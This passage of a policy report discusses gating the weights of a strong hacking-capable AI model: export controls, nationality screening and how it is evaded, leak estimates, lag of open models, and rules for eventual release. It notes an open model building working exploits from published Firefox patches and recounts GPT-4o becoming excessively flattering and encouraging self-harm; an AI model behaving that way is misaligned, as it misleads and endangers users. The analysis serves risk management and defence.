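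Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the evidence it had seen showed only that someone had asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter contained no details that would allow a comparison. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

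The shutdown is weak evidence against checking nationality before a download, because the scale was very different. Anthropic said Fable had hundreds of millions of users. Britain's One Login verified about 13,000 people a day for the company register. At that rate, checking 200 million users would take 42 years, while checking the example model's 10,000 applicants would take less than a day. But a directive that arrived after people had downloaded the weights would be harder for the host to carry out, because the host could not switch off the copies that foreign holders already had.

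The ban on Fable 5 was short. On 1 July, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had reversed it, but did not give the date or terms of the reversal. The paper also reported that the administration had meanwhile extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Access to the Mythos line stayed limited to selected organisations.

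The reversal left the law unclear. Someone who uses a hosted model never receives the weights, so it is debatable whether the developer has exported anything. A gated download is simpler because the file itself goes abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

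### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It excludes anything that developers have already open-sourced or published in a paper.

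For models, the draft turns on how a foreign user gets access. The ministry's spokesperson set out the main cases in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release of restricted AI technology | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model abroad | An export, with an automatic licence possible on the developer's own overseas cloud |
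| Foreign use of a restricted model through an API, an app or a website | Not an export of the model |
| AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned from export |

The restricted class in China's draft export rules includes models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The published weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would be exempt, but a successor of the same size would need an automatic licence. Xinhua reports that these licences are approved almost immediately on filing, so the draft wouldn't end open releases. But it would give the ministry advance notice of each release and an easy way to block it if policy changed.

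At the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the example model would fall well below 2 trillion parameters. But the draft also restricts using AI to find software flaws and bans using it to generate malicious code, and a strong hacking model can do both. Its developer could probably publish it with an automatic licence if officials put it in the restricted class, but could not release it if they put it in the banned class.

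A Chinese developer that shared the weights with 300 selected foreigners might not qualify for the open-source treatment, because the catalogue ordinarily controls private licensing to foreign recipients. If so, the draft, like US law, would give developers an incentive to publish a model rather than restrict access to it, because publishing would be legally simpler.

The public could comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, so a host should check the ministry's site for a final catalogue before relying on the details. Exporters already have to register before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad, a requirement that began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must state the recipient, destination, use and expected value. A developer can't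 name the recipients of a public download, and the announcement gives no procedure for registering one.

Open releases continued in the meantime. Within a week of the draft, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available to download.

Beijing had considered stricter options. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that commerce ministry officials had met three leading developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreigners' use of their best models, perhaps by barring public release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks officials will act only when security risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the goodwill and business that open models bring. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-designed pathogens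 could make the risks outweigh those benefits. Webster also suggests that officials may feel able to wait because American developers are ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first.

### Four ways to screen

A host can combine four tools, which answer different questions.

| Tool | What the host learns | How someone gets past it | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address blocking | Where the connection seems to come from | A virtual private network (VPN) or a rented server abroad | People whose address the database misplaces, and travellers |
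| List screening | Whether a name resembles a listed one | An alias, a front company or an unlisted colleague | People who share a name with a listed person |
| Declared nationality | What the applicant typed | A false answer | Honest applicants from excluded countries, wherever they live |
| Institutional assurance | That an organisation accepts responsibility for its users | A fake or careless institution | People without an institution, and staff whom a cautious one leaves out |

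Nobody seems to have published error rates for any of these at a model hub, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose 200 of the example model's 10,000 applicants live in embargoed places and half of them use a VPN. If the address database wrongly places 0.1% of the other 9,800 in an embargoed place, the host correctly blocks the 100 who don't use a VPN, misses the 100 who do, and blocks about 10 other applicants by mistake. Address blocking is cheap and shows a regulator that the host made an effort, but it mainly stops people who aren't trying to hide their location.

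List screening produces many more false alarms. The software flags similar names as well as exact matches, because people use aliases and names from Arabic, Persian, Chinese or Russian can be spelled in several ways. Suppose five applicants are on a list, and the software flags four of them along with 3% of everyone else. The host then gets about 304 alerts, of which only four (1.3%) are correct, and reviewing them all at 15 minutes each takes 76 hours. Screening only the 1,500 applicants who reach the purpose review would cut this to about 11 hours. The host should repeat the check before each new download, because governments keep adding names.

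Screening institutions is easier than screening people because there are fewer institutions and their names are more distinctive. The United States put the Harbin Institute of Technology on the Entity List in 2020. That might explain why the applicant hallowheart, who gave that affiliation, couldn't get Meta's SAM 3.

A menu asking for the applicant's country takes almost no work to add, and Hugging Face already offers one for gated models, but it screens out only applicants who answer truthfully. Even an identity check may not establish nationality, because an applicant can often pass with a driving licence, which usually doesn't state citizenship. A passport proves one nationality but doesn't show whether its holder has another.

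With institutional assurance, a university or company promises that everyone it gives access to the weights is eligible. This is the only practical way to cover all 6,000 people in the example, and many American universities already have export control offices. But those offices often avoid nationality checks by relying on an exclusion for fundamental research. The exclusion covers results that scientists intend to publish, not controlled software supplied for the research. A laboratory that accepted restricted weights might therefore have to start screening its students by citizenship, and some universities would refuse on principle.

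### Diaspora researchers and regional licences

An Iranian citizen doing a doctorate in Toronto passes an address check, and also passes a list check unless her name resembles a listed one. She fails a nationality check if she answers truthfully. An intelligence officer who works through a front company in Singapore can pass all four tests.

Screening is often stricter than the law requires. US sanctions on Iran depend mainly on where a person lives, so they don't usually prevent a company from serving an Iranian in Canada. Export controls on technology depend on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Iranian who became Canadian counts as Canadian. A host that asks for country of birth, or uses one country menu for both sets of rules, will reject people whom it could lawfully approve. A better form would ask separately for current residence, citizenship and permanent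 residence, and a person would review difficult cases.

Instead of blocking a whole country, a hub can apply for permission to serve it. GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 because of sanctions, and in January 2021 announced that it had a US government licence to offer its full service to developers in Iran. Getting the licence took time and lawyers, which a small host may not have, and a government that allows a hub to share ordinary code might not allow it to share a model that can break into computer systems.

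A total ban on foreign nationals would do far more damage than an embargo. If 40% of the 6,000 people in the example model's 300 laboratories were foreign nationals, the ban would exclude 2,400 of them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that the June directive barred most of those companies' engineers from their own models. Many foreign-born staff are American citizens, so this conclusion overstates the effect, but even a much smaller share of staff would include people a developer needs to test and secure the model.

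Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that sweeping controls could split international research teams. They could also harm safety work. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them.

Developers also set regional limits, usually to avoid regulation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 doesn't grant rights to the multimodal models to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that contain those models. Tencent has excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for some of its Hunyuan models. These terms may deter a company with lawyers, but they don't stop people in the excluded regions from downloading an ungated copy. A host that used similar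 terms for security would be relying on the people it worries about to obey them.

### Before publication or not at all

Country screening makes sense only while the host controls who gets a copy. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls have to apply at the right chokepoints. Blocking some countries from the public tier fails because one person in an allowed country can download the file and post it elsewhere. In the vetted-researcher tier, a screen can at least keep listed organisations from getting the weights directly.

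Screening adds less than it appears to when the host has already reviewed each applicant's identity, employer and purpose. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak the weights. Just Security points out that controls aimed at foreigners do little to prevent domestic misuse, and that foreign buyers can use thieves and intermediaries, as they have with restricted chips. It recommends that developers assess each model's risks and reserve dangerous models for vetted researchers, wherever they live. A host can follow that advice and still do the screening the law requires, but it shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence that an applicant is safe.

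To act before publication, governments have to require permission to publish, which raises a free-speech objection in the United States. American courts are suspicious of any requirement to get an official's approval before speaking, and in the 1990s and 2000s some judges treated computer source code as protected speech. Weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and they matter mostly for what they make a computer do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In other licensing cases, these have included short deadlines and quick access to a court. Such protections would be sensible even if weights turned out not to be speech, because a regulator that can delay a release indefinitely can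 suppress a model without having to justify a refusal. The objection applies to government licensing, and a private hub remains free to restrict access to what it hosts.

The main practical objection is that people shut out of American models will use Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a public download the day after the June directive, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

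These facts show that good substitutes exist, but not that export controls created the demand for them. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the directive affected at most the timing and advertising. The OpenRouter figures mostly cover the period before June 2026, and the United States had no working controls on models during that time. Low prices are a simpler explanation for much of the growth. OpenRouter's customers also shop around, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The argument is more convincing about the future, since a foreign company that saw Fable disappear overnight has a good reason not to depend on it.

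Whether users switch to Chinese models also depends on the Chinese government. Just Security has warned that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. This is likely as long as China keeps approving releases, but if it started refusing them, users would have fewer alternatives.

The US government might try to close off that route. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table". According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, officials have suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. If a Chinese developer were sanctioned, an American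 hub would have to screen the people who upload models as well as those who download them. Copies already on private machines and foreign sites would keep working.

For the example model, the substitution argument is weak during the first six months, because by assumption nobody can download an equally capable model. The host will turn down 9,700 of the 10,000 applicants in any case, and can offer many of them hosted access where the law allows. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears, both the intelligence officer and a researcher whom the host excluded for her nationality can download that model instead.

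## Moving models between tiers over time

Once an equally capable open-weight model is public, keeping the example model in the vetted-researcher tier does little good, because an attacker can download the public model instead. The restriction still prevents 9,700 applicants from studying the example model, and it requires the 300 holders to secure their copies and the host to pay reviewers. The public model can't replace the example model for all research, since studying why a particular model behaves as it does requires that model's weights. A host should therefore decide at the start how the restriction will end, which depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

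### How far behind open-weight models are

The most detailed estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with closed models that did about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

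In the first test, models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the second, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

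AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The network result is weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because AISI has only a few such networks, and none has active defenders. AISI also doesn't claim that the estimate predicts how soon open models will repeat the unusually large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

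Later tests suggest that open models kept improving but had not caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies that model as GLM-5.3.

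In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability by taking an open model's score and finding the first day a public closed model reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the lag over 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it from the length of the tasks that models can finish.

| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
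|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General index | The leading open models, on average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Open models as a group | 4.4 months |
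| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other fields.

The date of measurement also affects the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed. This may explain part of the difference between the July and October cyber figures. All these lags start when a closed model becomes public, but as Raschka notes, laboratories may have had equally strong private models earlier.

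A host shouldn't use one of these numbers directly, because they measure how long open models take to reach the frontier, and the example model is already behind it. The example model has a cyber score of 72, compared with 80 for the frontier and 60 for the best open-weight model. If open models take 6.5 months to close that 20-point gap and their scores rise steadily, they will gain the 12 points needed to match the example model in about 3.9 months. The six months that everyone expects for the example model is therefore fairly generous.

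### How many months a restriction buys

The restriction may also end early because of a leak. By the leak formula, the chance that no copy has leaked after t years is exp(−rnt), where r is each holder's yearly leak rate and n is the number of holders. Adding up that chance over a planned restriction of T years gives the average time before the weights become public:

E = ∫₀ᵀ exp(−rnt) dt = (1 − exp(−rnT)) / (rn)

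With 300 holders and a leak rate of 0.1%, rn is 0.3 leaks a year. Over six months, E is (1 − exp(−0.15)) / 0.3, or 0.46 years (about 5.6 months). At a leak rate of 1%, E is 3.1 months.

| Months until an equal open-weight model appears | Average months bought at 0.1% | Average months bought at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

At the higher rate of 1%, a longer restriction hardly helps. Doubling it from six months to twelve makes it last only three weeks longer on average. Even a permanent restriction would last only four months on average, because 300 holders produce a leak about every four months. Reducing the number of holders helps much more. With 20 holders at the same rate, the six-month restriction lasts 5.7 months on average. Admitting the 300 holders in monthly groups of 50 would make it last 4.5 months.

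The time before a leak varies widely around these averages. At 1%, there is a 22% chance of a leak in the first month and a 22% chance that the weights stay contained for all six months. A host that promises software makers three months may not be able to keep that promise.

### What defenders could do with the time

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with the strongest closed models can act before everyone else gets similar abilities. Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3. Someone then has to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it.

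Publishing a fix can help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix and work out what flaw it repairs before the update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model built working attacks for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders are therefore safer only once users have installed the fix.

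Suppose, optimistically, that fixes for every vulnerability the example model can find are ready on the first day. If half of the remaining unpatched office computers get the update each month, 12% are still vulnerable after 3.1 months and 2% after 5.6 months. If half of the remaining unpatched hospital equipment gets it every six months, 70% is still vulnerable after 3.1 months and 52% after 5.6 months. The restriction would protect offices fairly well, but hospitals would need other measures, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet.

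Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes the opposing view that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions. He has some reason to think so, because his company used GLM-5.2 to investigate during its July breach, after the guardrails on American models hindered the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

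That episode suggests a badly run restriction could hurt defenders more than attackers. The months of restriction help only if the people who maintain widely used software have access to the model from the start. Most of them need only hosted access, though a few might need fine-tuning. Thinking Machines cites the winning team in a US government competition, which fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

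### Four rules for opening up

| Rule | When the weights become public | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | On a date set at the start | Everyone can plan for it | Events may make the date too early or too late |
| Trigger | When an open-weight model performs as well in tests | The restriction ends when it stops being useful | The result depends on the choice of test |
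| Sunset rule | On a set date or event, unless someone renews the restriction | Whoever wants to continue has to justify it | Renewal can become routine |
| Evidence-based stages | When evidence about the model and its surroundings supports it | Preparedness counts | There may be no end |

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before. Z.ai later published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose for their strongest hacking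 models.

Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but not to get most users to install the fixes. If they installed them at the office computers' rate, 71% would still be vulnerable. If the host of the example model instead sets a six-month delay and an equal model appears after four months, researchers needlessly lose two months of access. If no equal model has appeared when the delay ends, the host will publish the world's strongest open hacking model.

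In principle, a trigger avoids both mistakes. DeepSeek's L1 threshold already works this way, rising with each stronger open-weight release.

The difficulty is deciding when another model has caught up. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A host that relied on CyberGym alone would have concluded that open models had reached the frontier, but Epoch's broader cyber index put the same model six to seven months behind. When a test gives partial credit, a model might also match the example model's score but lack its most dangerous skill. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws.

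A trigger can also go off by luck. Suppose five open-weight models can each solve 66% of cyber tasks, six points below the example model. On a 100-task test, each has about a 12% chance of scoring 72 or more, so there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one does. A host should therefore retest any apparent match on new tasks before it publishes anything.

Under a sunset rule, the restriction lapses unless someone makes a case for keeping it. This protects researchers from a host that never reviews the restriction. None of the developers discussed here seems to have adopted such a rule for weights. For the example model, the rule could end the restriction after six months but allow three-month renewals, each requiring published evidence that no open-weight model has caught up and that defenders still need the time.

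Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages, which could begin with hosted use by a limited group, widen to monitored public use, and eventually reach open weights. Vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could get white-box access. The company would use what it learns at each stage to inform the next. During monitored public use, for instance, it would see what people try to do with the model while it can still stop them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues favour staged deployment for a similar reason in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), because a developer can still change its safeguards or plans if unexpected uses appear.

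Thinking Machines says that a model moves to the next stage only if evidence about the model and the world's preparedness for it supports the move, so the stages don't automatically end in publication. This is the only one of the four rules that directly considers whether hospitals and software makers are ready. But the company hasn't yet said what evidence would be enough, how to measure readiness or what should stop a model from advancing. Until it does, a developer that wants to keep selling hosted access could keep calling the world unprepared.

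A combination is probably best for the example model. Stages can govern who gets access during the six months, a confirmed match by an open-weight model can end the restriction early, and a sunset rule can stop the restriction from continuing by default.

### Who should decide

The developer shouldn't make this decision alone, because it has money at stake either way. It may want to keep selling hosted access or to get publicity from an open release. It can also change its own rules. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy was gone from the company's website on 4 December, a day after publication. The article gives no reason, and the company may only have been revising the policy. Still, a host that wants applicants to trust a sunset date should put it in the agreements it signs with them.

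Testers who don't work for the developer should judge whether an open-weight model has caught up. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its hosted release and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights, so public bodies can work fast enough to be useful. But they called the assessment preliminary and had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark. A decision to publish weights should rest on more evidence than that, including a test with the safeguards off.

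Whether defenders are ready is more a matter of judgement. A panel of software maintainers, hospital or power grid operators, and outside researchers could advise the host. The panel could check what share of the serious flaws the model has found now have fixes, and what share of users have installed them. It should include researchers because maintainers will nearly always want more time, and the lost research won't be theirs.

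Governments could require such a process but mostly haven't. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models apparently doesn't cover open models so far.

### Restricting a model after publication

Moving a public model to a stricter tier is much less effective than opening a restricted one. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. When testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month.

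Suppose the example model had been in the public tier for a month and 10,000 people had downloaded it before the host restricted access. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of posting the file elsewhere, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.005%. The host would have to assume that a determined attacker could find a copy.

Delisting a model (removing it from the hub) still has some value. Casper and colleagues accept that it can make a model much less accessible. It stops programs from downloading the model automatically and keeps newcomers from finding it in a search. Companies that care about their reputation will probably stop building on it. The hub can also remove fine-tuned versions, and if it had collected users' contact details through a click-through gate, it could write to them to explain the danger.

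How much this helps depends on who causes the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many of the people who misuse these tools may have little technical skill, so making the models harder to find could prevent some abuse. It would do less to stop a criminal group that wants to use the example model to break into a bank, because the group will search for longer.

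Delisting a model also has drawbacks. Scientists who published results on it can no longer direct others to an official copy, and people who look for it elsewhere may download a tampered copy. A hub could reduce both problems by keeping the original available to vetted researchers and publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, so anyone can check whether a copy is genuine.

### When one developer publishes recklessly

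Triggers share a weakness with relative thresholds in that the least careful developer decides the outcome for everyone. If someone publishes an equal hacking model after two months, the restriction on the example model limits access to that capability for two months at most, however well the host has vetted the model's holders. Every other host with a similar model and trigger would open its model at about the same time.

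The marginal-risk reply applies here too, since other hosts can't undo the release by keeping their own models restricted. Those restrictions could even reward the reckless developer by leaving it as the only supplier of open weights at that level. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, applies similar reasoning to the United States and wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

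That might draw ordinary users and businesses to safer models, but it wouldn't do much to stop attackers, who can choose the most dangerous model available. The example model could still add risk if it ran on cheaper hardware than the reckless release or were easier to fine-tune.

A host can allow for this by reviewing the restriction within a fixed period after a match, say two weeks, instead of publishing automatically. During the review, it can confirm the other model's scores and compare what the two models cost to run. If the example model would give attackers no additional help, the host should publish it. If it would put the same attacks within reach of many more people, the host can reasonably renew the restriction for a short period and publish the evidence for doing so.

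The host can't prevent someone else's release, but it can plan for one. It should give the maintainers of the most widely used software access on the first day and ask them to fix the worst flaws first, because they may have only two months instead of six.
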